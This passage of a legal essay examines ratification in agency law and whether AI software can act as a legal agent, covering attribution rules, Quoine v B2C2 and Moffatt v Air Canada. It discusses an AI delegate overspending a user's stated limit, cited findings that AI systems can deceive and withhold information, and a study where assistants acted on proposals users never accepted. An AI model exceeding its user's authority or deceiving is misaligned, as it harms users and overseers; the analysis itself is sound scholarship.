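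Nelson, writing for the majority, held that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls. Unlike AC Referral, the collectors named the company whose loans they were collecting. The audits could show that USA Funds either knew what was happening or knew enough to look further. Bybee dissented and saw no real factual dispute about ratification for a jury to decide.

The majority's approach is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, which the court revised in March 2025. It requires the principal to have made a "conscious and affirmative decision" with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The comment on the instruction cites cases from 1963 and 1974. A jury that applied the instruction literally would probably have to clear a company that suspected the truth and chose not to check, even though section 4.06 is meant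 to hold such a company responsible.

### The whole transaction

Under section 4.07, a principal must ratify the whole of a transaction or none of it. In Kleinberger's example, Rebecca sells Vladi's car for $500 without authority and promises the buyer a 90-day warranty. Vladi can't take the $500 and reject the warranty, because the buyer agreed to pay $500 for a car with a warranty.

If Vladi accepts the sale and merely adds that he won't honor the warranty, he has ratified both the sale and the warranty. But if he makes clear that he will sell only without the warranty, he has ratified nothing, and the buyer can accept his new terms or walk away.

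The same rule covers how the agent got the deal. If Rebecca lied about the car's mileage to persuade the buyer, Vladi takes on the legal consequences of the lie when he ratifies the sale, as long as he knew she had lied or had accepted the risk of not knowing.

### Ratifying too late

A ratification takes effect from the day of the act, which lawyers call "relating back", but it does not override rights that outsiders have acquired in the meantime. For example, if an agent sells a painting without authority on Monday, and the owner sells it to somebody else on Tuesday, the owner can't take it away from Tuesday's buyer by ratifying Monday's sale.

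The English Court of Appeal applied relation back broadly in *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889). Lambert offered to buy a company's sugar works, and the managing director accepted on the company's behalf without authority. Lambert then withdrew his offer before the board ratified the acceptance. Normally a person may withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. But because the ratification related back, the court treated the offer as accepted from the day the managing director accepted it. Lambert had therefore withdrawn too late and was bound.

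One objection is that Lambert was committed to the company while the company was not committed to him. Its board could have watched the market and rejected the deal if a better buyer came along. In the company's favor, Lambert believed he had a contract, so the ratification only gave him what he thought he already had. DeMott finds that consent doesn't settle the matter. The board had agreed to nothing when Lambert withdrew, but it later agreed to a contract dating from before the withdrawal.

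English law limits the rule slightly. The principal must ratify within a reasonable time, and if the agent expressly accepts subject to the principal's approval, the other side may withdraw until the principal approves.

Section 4.05 of the American Restatement rejects the result in *Bolton Partners*. A third party who shows an intention to withdraw before the principal ratifies is not bound. Ratification also comes too late if circumstances have changed so much that binding the third party would be unfair. In the standard illustration, an agent without authority contracts to sell land with a house on it, and the house burns down the next day. The owner can't then ratify and hold the buyer to the contract, although the buyer may choose to go ahead. A third party who learns that the agent lacked authority and makes other arrangements relying on that is not bound either.

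The American rule seems fairer, since each side can get out until the principal commits. But it lets third parties withdraw for opportunistic reasons, apparently even if they knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. German law doesn't let a third party withdraw if they knew, and Dutch law doesn't if they only want a better deal elsewhere. An American principal can also ratify without telling the third party, so someone who withdraws on Friday may learn that the principal had already ratified on Thursday.

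Under German law, the third party can also end the uncertainty by demanding an answer. If the principal does not give one within two weeks, the law treats the silence as a refusal. One version of a set of European contract principles treated a failure to answer in time as ratification, but a later version treated it as a refusal.

American law might still have held Lambert to the contract through apparent authority. A principal there can use an agent's apparent authority to bind a third party, so if a managing director's position made it reasonable to think that he could sell the works, there was a contract before Lambert withdrew. In England, apparent authority can be used only against the principal, so a company in this position has to ratify. DeMott has found very few American cases in which a principal relied on apparent authority to bind a third party. American principals seldom rely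 on ratification either, and it is nearly always the third party who argues that a principal ratified.

### What happens to the agent

Ratification binds the principal and the third party to each other. An agent who claimed to act for the principal is then no longer liable to the third party on the deal. Ratification usually also ends the principal's claim against the agent and restores any commission the agent would have earned. In Kleinberger's example, Edmund sells Peter's goods to Lucy without authority, and Peter decides to go through with the sale. Peter can't then sue Edmund on the ground that somebody else would have paid more, even if he can prove it.

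Without this release, Peter could keep any gains from the sale and make Edmund pay for any losses. He would have no reason to turn down even a mediocre deal, because Edmund would in effect be guaranteeing it. If Peter knows the facts and is free to refuse the deal, it is fair that he bears its risks when he accepts it.

Peter is not always free to refuse to ratify. Suppose Lucy resells the goods to an innocent buyer and never pays. Peter can't easily get the goods back, so he sues Lucy for the price, which means treating the sale as valid. Edmund remains liable for whatever Peter loses, because section 4.02 makes an exception where a principal ratifies to avoid a loss. DeMott describes another example, based on a California case from 1907. An agent lends the principal's money without authority, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal affirms the loan by filing a claim in the bankruptcy,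 but does so only to recover some of the money, so the agent is not released.

An agent who obtains the ratification by misleading the principal can't benefit from it either.

In other legal systems, more depends on what the principal says. In France and Belgium, a principal can ratify and expressly reserve the right to sue the agent. English law lets a principal ratify for one purpose and not for another, so the principal can keep the contract and still sue an agent who misbehaved. This doesn't conflict with the rule against partial ratification, because that rule protects the third party, who loses nothing if the principal has a claim against the agent.

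### The next unauthorized act

A principal who ratifies an act accepts something that has already happened. The agent has actual authority to do it again only if the principal gives some sign that he may. After Sally accepts the BMW, Ralph still can't buy her a Toyota, because she said she was giving up her rule against foreign cars for that one bargain.

Repeated approval is different, because an agent may reasonably read a pattern as permission, as Bill Hogan did when he hired his brother again. The same facts can therefore support claims of both ratification and implied authority. Henderson argued that by tolerating the collectors' methods year after year, USA Funds had both ratified their past calls and given them implied authority to make more. A principal who wants to accept one act without encouraging another should say that it is an exception.

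### Ana uses the ticket

Ana lands and opens an email from her assistant. It says that the client has moved the meeting and that the only suitable ticket cost $170. She takes the train.

The assistant bought the ticket for Ana, in her name, so she can ratify the purchase. She also knew the price. Section 98 of the older Restatement, which a Pennsylvania court quoted in *DeSilvio v. Restauire*, covers a principal who knowingly receives something that she could claim only through the unauthorized act. Ana had no right to a seat on that train without the purchase, so she ratified it by sitting there. She can't tell the railway that she ratified only $150 of the price.

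Her complaint against the assistant normally ends there as well, even if she had a meeting in an hour and no other way to get to it. The client and the railway caused that difficulty, and the assistant's purchase got her out of it. If she could have returned the ticket for a full refund, she freely chose to keep it and should bear the cost.

If the ticket was nonrefundable, she has a better argument. The assistant had already spent her $170, and she could get something for it only by traveling, so she can argue that she ratified to avoid a loss. Even then she may have little to claim, because no cheaper ticket would have got her there, and if she would have paid $170 herself, she has lost nothing. If she emailed "I'll use it, but you owe me $20," she would preserve her claim in France. In the United States, the email would mainly be evidence of why she used the ticket.

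Now suppose the email says only "Your train is booked" and includes a barcode. Ana assumes the fare was under $150 and travels. She has not ratified the purchase, because she did not know the price, which is material on any definition. It is the amount she has to pay and the one thing she had set a limit on. She also had no particular reason to check. The new date only weakly suggested a higher fare, and she could expect an assistant who had gone over her limit to mention it. It would be different if she knew that tickets for that day never cost less than $160, because she would then be in much the same position as the buyer of the chandelier.

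The railway will probably keep its money even without ratification. Ana has taken the journey and can't give it back, so the railway can claim its fair value, which Kleinberger notes courts often measure by the contract price. If letting the assistant use her card made it look authorized to the railway, the railway doesn't need ratification. But without ratification, the assistant is still answerable to Ana for any loss from going over the limit.

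She may still ratify the purchase when the $170 appears on her card statement. Having taken the journey is not enough to ratify it, since she can no longer refuse the journey. But if she sends her employer the receipt as an ordinary travel expense and says nothing to the assistant for months, the assistant can fairly conclude that she has accepted the price.

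## Whether software can be an agent in law, and who is bound by what it does

The rules on authority, asking first and ratification all assume that Ana's assistant is an agent in the legal sense. If the assistant is software, most lawyers who have written about the question would call it a tool she was using. The railway's right to the $170 would then depend on other rules, mostly written for electronic commerce, under which what Ana had authorized matters much less.

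### Why a program is not an agent

Only a person can be a principal or an agent. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* tries to separate persons from "mere instrumentalities". Companies and governments count as persons because they can have rights and obligations of their own. Comment e to section 1.04 classes computer programs as instrumentalities, at least "at present". It treats a program that malfunctions like any other faulty tool, even if neither its designer nor its user could have foreseen the malfunction.

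That comment dates from 2006, but DeMott, the Restatement's sole Reporter, still takes this view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik writes in a review of that article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), that DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and as the legal agent of neither. Its ability to work for hours without supervision does not change this. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches the same conclusion for Britain, Australia and the United States in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). McCullagh considers "AI agent" a description of what the software does, not an accurate legal label.

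The main obstacle is that a program can't consent to act for anyone. It also can't take on a duty of loyalty, and it has no assets, so Ana could not collect $20 from it. Desai and Riedl add that agency law disciplines agents through lost pay, damages and sometimes prosecution, none of which deters a program.

These reasons are not equally strong. Many human agents have no money, and they are still agents. The lack of consent and legal personality matters more, but a legislature could change that by statute, since the law confers personality. Software doesn't gain personality just by becoming more capable.

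The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that making software a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has given personality to nonhuman things for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but each of them has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and giving it legal status would not supply one. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) also rejects personhood. It argues that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and that this achieves what personhood is supposed to achieve in practice.

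### The case for using agency law anyway

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for treating programs as agents in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls the book the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Chopra and White argued that courts could treat programs as agents without first making them legal persons. Roman law offered a precedent, because slaves had no legal personality but could make contracts that bound their masters.

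Their practical argument is that agency law would be fairer to users. If a program is only a tool, its user risks being bound by whatever it does, however strange. Under agency law, the user would be bound only by what fell within the program's actual or apparent authority. A seller who could see that a program had gone beyond what its user wanted would bear the loss.

Changes in the technology don't settle whether software can be an agent in law. In 2006 DeMott compared software agents to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine". Kolt thinks such descriptions are out of date, because AI systems can now deceive people and strategically withhold information. Kolt is right about the technology, but a guard dog also acts on its own and sometimes disobeys, and nobody thinks it is its owner's agent. Unpredictability is a reason to be careful with a thing and perhaps to make its owner pay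 for what it does, but the law can deal with both without treating the thing as an agent.

### Borrowing one doctrine at a time

Some writers accept that software is not an agent but want to apply parts of agency law to it by analogy. DeMott warns that borrowing selectively risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". The doctrines were made to fit together, so someone who adopts one may also have to accept others they don't want.

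DeMott's example is imputed knowledge. The law treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if it is material to the agent's duties. If a building manager knows that the stairs are rotten, the owner can't escape a claim by saying that nobody told them. If the rule applied to AI, the law would treat a company as knowing every material fact that its system had processed or inferred, and perhaps every one that the system could reasonably have inferred. It would likewise treat Ana as knowing the material facts in her two years of email, including a change to the railway's refund terms in a message she never opened.

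DeMott sees some advantages in imputing knowledge this way. Outsiders who sue a company often struggle to prove what it knew, and imputation would simplify these lawsuits and make the opacity of AI systems matter less. Mik is wary because the doctrine was made for knowledge in human brains, and it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows" from its weights, the numbers set during training.

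The difficulty seems smaller for documents that a system has read on the job, since a log can show which ones it opened. The number of documents is a greater problem, because we can expect a manager who learns about rotten stairs to mention them, while a system may process a million messages without flagging any. But a company should not be able to avoid knowing about complaints by having software read them instead of staff. A rule limited to facts that the company set the system to look for might be a reasonable compromise.

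DeMott is more willing to borrow apparent authority, which could provide "anchor points for liability" when somebody presents a tool to outsiders as if it were an agent. A customer can't see what instructions a company gave its software or whether the software is working properly.

Mik disagrees on two grounds. First, if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does, so the doctrine adds nothing. Second, the doctrine requires the customer to believe that one party is acting for another, but most people who deal with a shopping bot on Amazon's website would think they were dealing with Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well if the software runs unseen in the background or if both sides use software.

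The second objection is convincing for a company's own website, but less so for a personal delegate. If a program writes to a small hotel, "I'm Ana's assistant and would like to book a room for her," the owner may well picture two parties and wonder whether the assistant is allowed to book. The first objection still applies, though, because the hotel doesn't need apparent authority if the law treats the booking as Ana's own.

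### Agency law as a list of problems to solve

Kolt also uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when a person delegates work to an AI agent, which can be useful even if the law binds no one. Suppose a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, which customers the agent may target, or how it may target them. Kolt expects AI agents to need rules of interpretation like those for human agents, and suggests training them to be uncertain about what their users want, which should make them more likely to ask.

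Other duties are harder to apply to AI agents. The duty to inform depends on what the agent knows or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. A human agent needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in emergencies and similar cases. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create further agents to help with a job, and it is unclear whether these should report to the agent that created them or to the human user.

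Kolt is less hopeful about the usual remedies, because incentives, monitoring and lawsuits may work badly on systems that act very quickly, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that the developer continues to shape how an AI agent behaves while the agent works for somebody else, and that agency law has no adequate tools for such a "shadow principal". Lee would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

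Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for engineers, who can meet some of its aims better than the law does. The law can order a human agent to report to the principal, but the agent may disobey. Engineers can build a program that has little room to disobey. Desai and Riedl also rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. A seller's API accepts only the kinds of request it was built for and can require proof of who is sending them. Desai and Riedl conclude that an AI agent can't buy even a pint of blueberries without the seller's cooperation.

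This may give sellers too much credit. Kolt describes how Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, much as a person would. A seller with an ordinary website may not notice that the customer is software, and certainly won't have checked what its user allowed. Controls on the user's side seem more dependable. If Ana's delegate can pay only with a card that declines anything over $150, it can't buy the $170 ticket, whatever it concludes about her wishes.

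### How attribution binds the user

Attribution is a legal rule that treats a computer's output as the act of a particular person, so a contract made by software can bind the user even if no agent is involved.

Long before AI agents existed, courts treated companies as bound by what their computers did. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed car policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated. Legislation followed in the 1990s, when companies were already letting their computers exchange orders.

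The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and under the official comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's own.

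"Electronic agent" is an unfortunate name, because the drafters meant a tool. They explain in their comments that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own. But they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and they expected courts to take account of it.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 addresses many of the same issues. Under the act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act leaves the question of when an action is attributable to other law.

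The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) has the most detailed rules. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators in 2025. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it shows fairly clearly how governments were thinking about AI. It covers any computer system that can act without a person reviewing each step, including systems whose output nobody can fully predict.

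Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed. Two companies that trade through software might agree, for example, that an order counts as the buyer's if it comes from a particular account. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for contracts between businesses, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft.

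Under the guide, that person is whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It matters who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The user's state of mind is irrelevant, so the user doesn't need to have known about each step. Under article 7(3), an unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

The model law leaves agency law in place, because the user of a system may be acting for somebody else. If Ana's human assistant had used a booking program to buy the $170 ticket, article 7 would probably attribute the purchase to the assistant. The assistant's authority would then determine whether the purchase bound Ana. If Ana uses the program herself, no assistant's authority is at issue.

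Attribution establishes whose act it was, and the guide keeps this separate from liability. Contract law still determines whether the act created a contract and whether anyone can get out of it. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a user's failure to comply with the law.

### Outputs that nobody expected

A rule that attributes everything software does to the user can be harsh when the software does something absurd. Article 8 of the model law gives the user limited protection. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it *and* the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

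Suppose a program that normally orders ten boxes of printer paper for a small office orders ten thousand. A supplier that has served the office for years should realize something is wrong, so it can't insist on the sale, but one that has never heard of the office might have no reason to doubt the order. The article also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, so it could apply if a hacker had taken over the program.

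Article 8 is optional. Some who helped draft the model law thought existing contract law could deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it. The leading case on how existing law deals with such outputs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 traded on it using a program that set prices from market data. The program's developer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether to use when there was too little data. In April 2017 Quoine updated its systems and cut off its own pricing program by mistake, and most orders for that currency pair disappeared. The exchange's software then wrongly treated some customers who had traded with borrowed funds as short of collateral, so it closed their positions and bought ether for them at the best price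 on offer.

That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible, but it noticed the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, because they took place between machines. The majority therefore looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen, and found that he neither knew nor ought to have known, at any time up to the trades, that somebody would accept the 10-bitcoin price only by mistake. The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contract. Quoine lost the breach of contract claim by four judges to one, but won on a separate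 claim about trusts.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it was wrong to give so much weight to what a programmer had in mind beforehand. He asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and the law should allow the trades to be undone.

The majority's approach suits the programs in that case, which the courts described as deterministic, meaning that they always did the same thing when given the same input. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so it made sense to ask him why. The approach suits a language model much less well, because no programmer chooses what it will offer a particular seller on a particular day. The engineers who trained it may never have thought about cryptocurrency. Mance's question is easier to answer for such systems.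 UNCITRAL considered a rule that would determine whose state of mind counts from how a system was designed and the circumstances in which it was used, but left the matter to judges.

Article 8 might have given the buyers in *Quoine* a better chance. They could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and a reasonable trader in B2C2's position would have known that. But the article applies "unless otherwise agreed", and B2C2 would have pointed to the term that made completed orders irreversible.

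### A company and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a small claim that the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt visited the airline's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to give the reduced fare.

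Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

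The argument would have been bad even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because companies are generally answerable for what employees tell customers in the course of their work. The decision is famous but narrow. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given misleading information. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for Air Canada. It also didn't need to rely on apparent authority, which supports Mik's point that people see a website and its chatbot as one thing.

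A California statute has since barred defendants from making a similar argument, that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). The firm sees a general trend toward holding the people and companies behind an AI agent accountable. It says federal cybersecurity and national security agencies have signaled that companies should govern and monitor their AI agents and be able to explain what the agents do.

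Rules for consumers are less developed. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner put forward the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing AI agents, according to The Regulatory Review. Forkast reports that it would set up a registration system under the Federal Trade Commission and has not become law. The commission has mainly pursued companies over claims about their products. In May 2026 it reached a $930,000 settlement with CMG Media over an "Active Listening" tool that did not exist. Such cases help people who bought something that didn't work as advertised, but not users whose software worked but spent too much.

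Responsibility is also less clear when an outsider hijacks the software. McCullagh argues that developers and companies deploying AI are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. Otherwise, victims may have a claim only against a hacker whom nobody can find. McCullagh considers this a reason to think about strict liability or compulsory insurance.

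### Who is bound by Ana's ticket

If Ana's software delegate bought the $170 ticket, the railway can very probably hold her to the purchase. She used the software to book trains, so the booking was her act under UETA and would also be her act under the model law. The railway could not see her limit, and article 8 would not help her, because an extra $20 should hardly make a seller suspicious.

A human assistant's purchase would have bound her only if the assistant had authority or she ratified the purchase. The difference is often small in practice, because letting the assistant use her card could have created apparent authority.

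The difference is larger if the seller knows about the limit. Suppose Ana had told the railway that her assistant could spend no more than $150. A human assistant would then have had no apparent authority to pay $170, and Ana could have refused the ticket. Under article 8, besides the railway's knowledge, Ana must show that she could not reasonably have expected the software to overspend, which would be hard if it had done so twice before. She might still escape through the ordinary law of mistake, or by arguing that her message was part of what the two sides had agreed. But read literally, the model law can bind a user where a human agent would plainly have lacked authority. Chopra and White wanted to avoid this harshness to users.

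Attribution may still depend partly on authority, however. Article 7 refers to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". If Ana had set the software up only to sort her email and it bought a ticket, it is unclear whether she used it for the purpose of buying one. Under the guide's approach, the person with the strongest link could still be Ana, whose card the software used and who got the ticket, or it could be the company that gave an email sorter the ability to shop. A court that gave weight to the words "for that purpose" would have to ask what Ana had set the software up to do, which is close to asking what authority it had.

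Once the railway has been paid, what Ana authorized matters mainly in any dispute between her and the software's provider. The model law expressly leaves any claim she has against the provider to other law. She would start with her contract with the provider, but Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. She would have a better claim if the provider had advertised that the software never exceeds a spending limit.

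The provider could be an agent, because a company can consent, owe duties and pay damages. A federal judge in California accepted a version of this argument in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Derek Mobley had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. The judge allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent under discrimination statutes, because they had delegated the screening of applicants to it. The ruling concerned those statutes and came at an early stage, so it doesn't show that a company selling a booking assistant becomes the common-law agent of everyone who uses it. Like the dry cleaner, a provider may do useful work for Ana without being her agent. If it did agree to be her agent, all the rules on authority would apply to the provider, and the software would be the tool it used to do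 the job.

Even where no agency exists, a court may need to decide whether software behaved as its user was entitled to expect, and an engineer must decide the same thing before anyone sues. Both can use a tested method from agency law and ask whether a reasonable human assistant with the same instructions and information would have believed that Ana wanted the ticket bought at $170.

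## Whether correctly predicting a person's wishes gives software authority

Suppose Ana's software delegate had no evidence that she treated price limits as approximate. It bought the $170 ticket only because its preference model gave a 97% chance that she would agree, and the model was right. The railway can probably hold her to the purchase whether or not the software had permission, because the law treats what her software does as her own act. But permission matters if she complains to the software's provider, and to the engineers who decide what such a system may do by itself.

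The argument that the software had permission starts from the premise that an agent should act as the principal would have acted. After two years of Ana's email, a preference model may be better at predicting what she would do than a newly hired human assistant, whose reasonable guesses about her instructions can amount to authority. If the model's guesses are better, it seems odd that only the assistant's can give authority.

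DeMott provides the strongest legal support for the argument that correctly predicting a person's wishes gives software authority. She says that an agent deciding how to act must interpret instructions "as the agent reasonably understands the principal would wish." In effect, the agent should choose as the principal would at that moment, ignoring any wish the principal has since dropped. A preference model is also meant to predict what the person would choose now.

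But DeMott describes how to interpret instructions the agent has *received*. A prediction about Ana can help show whether "under $150" was a firm ceiling. The argument would also let the prediction replace permission she never gave.

### The letter that arrives too late

Another of DeMott's examples shows the difference between wanting an act and authorizing it. A principal writes to enlarge an agent's authority, but the agent acts before the letter arrives. Suppose a menagerie's owner lets an agent spend up to $10,000 on an animal. On Monday the owner mails a letter raising the limit to $20,000. On Tuesday the agent buys a zebra for $15,000, and the letter arrives on Wednesday.

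The agent had no actual authority on Tuesday, even though the owner wanted exactly this kind of purchase and had said so in writing. Correctly predicting the owner's wishes could not supply that authority, because actual authority requires a manifestation from the principal that the agent knows of when acting, and the only limit this agent knew of was $10,000.

The rule matters even though the owner will probably ratify the purchase. If matching her wishes were enough to give an agent authority, an agent who ignored a limit and happened to guess right would be in the same position as one who had permission. The owner could then never rely on a limit to keep a decision in her own hands.

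Not everything Ana said or did expresses assent to somebody acting for her, so a defender of the preference model can't establish authority just by pointing out that the model's data consist of her words and actions. If she once told a friend that she would pay anything to avoid the bus, she revealed a preference without giving anybody permission to act for her.

Current AI agents are poor at telling preferences from permission. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining cold sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version of the conversation the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without responding. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second, because a user's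 dislike of sales pitches does not authorize the assistant to reject them.

An agent got credit only if it handled both versions correctly. The researchers combined four models with six ways of storing or omitting the conversation history, and the best combination scored 0.23. Tossing a coin each time to decide whether to act or ask would score about 0.25. All four models were smaller and cheaper, so the strongest models might do better.

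More information sometimes made the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues gave one model the text of the assistant's earlier proposals, it carried out ignored proposals in 53% of cases, up from 26%. Telling the models which proposals the user had accepted usually helped, and it raised one model's score on the paired test from 0.09 to 0.34. A software delegate therefore seems to need a record of what its user has agreed to, separate from its record of what the user likes.

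### Actual and hypothetical consent

The menagerie's owner had made a decision, whereas a preference model may be predicting a decision that the person has never made. Philosophers call it hypothetical consent when a person has not agreed but would agree if asked.

Suppose a woman would sell her old bicycle to a neighbor for $50. He still can't leave $50 on her doorstep and ride away, because she hasn't agreed to the sale. Her willingness to sell only gives him a good reason to ask her.

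She gets a price she would have accepted, but if her neighbor had knocked, she might have noticed how much he wanted the bicycle and held out for $60. She also loses the power to keep something she is inclined to sell. If accurate predictions were enough to give authority, people could refuse only what they were already going to refuse, and it would be pointless to say, "I'd probably agree, but ask me first." A better model might predict that she wants her neighbor to ask, but that would protect her only as long as the prediction was right. If she tells him to ask first, he has to ask whatever the model predicts.

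Hypothetical consent has more force when nobody can get actual consent. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient who needs urgent help, partly because the patient would presumably agree. If the patient is awake, understands the situation and refuses, a prediction that she will be grateful later doesn't override her refusal.

German law gives hypothetical consent a larger role than the common law does, but even there, a correct prediction of a person's wishes mainly substitutes for asking them when their answer would come too late.

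### Turning the model on

The late letter shows that an agent must know of some manifestation, but it doesn't show how specific that manifestation must be. If the menagerie's owner had written in January, "Buy any animal you're confident I'd agree to," the agent could have bought the zebra on Tuesday without waiting for another letter. A user who turns on a preference model and lets it spend money may be giving much the same instruction.

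Agency law allows consent this general. DeMott describes a principal's consent to an agent's transactions as "an advance expression of the principal's will" that binds the principal to later deals within its scope, even if the principal would by then prefer not to be bound.

This is the best form of the argument from prediction, and it seems right. But the authority then comes from the user turning the model on, and the predictions matter only because she chose to let them matter.

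How much a user agreed to depends on how a reasonable assistant would read her choice. Turning on "learn my preferences" suggests that she wants better recommendations. Turning on "buy without asking when you're sure" gives much broader authority, though it would hardly cover buying a car. If the provider turned the setting on by default and the user never saw it, she has done nothing that anyone could read as assent, and a prediction that she would have turned it on herself doesn't change that.

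An agent also has to read a general setting together with specific instructions. If Ana turned on automatic buying in January and then in March asked for a train ticket under $150, a sensible human assistant would treat $150 as a limit, because she would otherwise have had little reason to mention a price.

Suppose Ana set no limit and the software bought something she would have refused. If her setting authorized whatever she would in fact approve, the software had no permission. If it authorized whatever the software could reasonably predict she would approve, she has to accept its reasonable mistakes. The second reading fits the law on human agents better, because an agent who reasonably misreads the principal still has actual authority. Under that reading, a user who turns on such a setting needs to know how accurate the predictions are.

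### What could make a prediction reasonable

A program may not have beliefs, but a court or an engineer can ask whether a careful person who knew how the prediction was produced would rely on it. That person would want to know how often the model is right about this particular user and this type of decision. The model's confidence should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The model also needs a way to detect that the user's wishes have changed.

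One person's record rarely supports a figure as high as 97%. Suppose Ana's email shows three occasions when a ticket cost more than her limit, and she accepted the price each time. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating chances from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

estimated chance = (acceptances + 1) / (occasions + 2)

This gives 4 out of 5, or 80%. Ana would need to have accepted a higher price 32 times in a row for the estimate to reach 97%. A model can be more confident than this if it uses other evidence, such as how she spends money in general. But much of its confidence may come from data about how *other people* behave.

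*Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without a request, separates uncertainty by its cause. An assistant that is about to close the blinds may know only what most people like, it may know this user's general preference but not whether she is working on her screen now, or it may have an unreliable sensor. All three cases could produce the same confidence percentage, but only in the first does the assistant lack evidence about the user's own preference.

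### How accurate digital twins are

Digital twins are the best-studied preference models. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, taking each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The twins' test questions came from classic experiments on judgment and from a study in which people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price.

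The twins were 71.7% accurate, random guessing was 59.2% accurate, and people who answered the same questions again a few weeks later were 81.7% consistent with themselves. The twins therefore covered only about 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency. Dividing the twins' accuracy by people's consistency gives a higher figure, 88%, but random guessing gets 72% on the same measure.

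In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes. This was a harder test, because many of the questions were new and the results could not have been in the model's training data. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers were 74.8% accurate, and twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, were 74.6% accurate. The same language model was 73.4% accurate with no information about the person.

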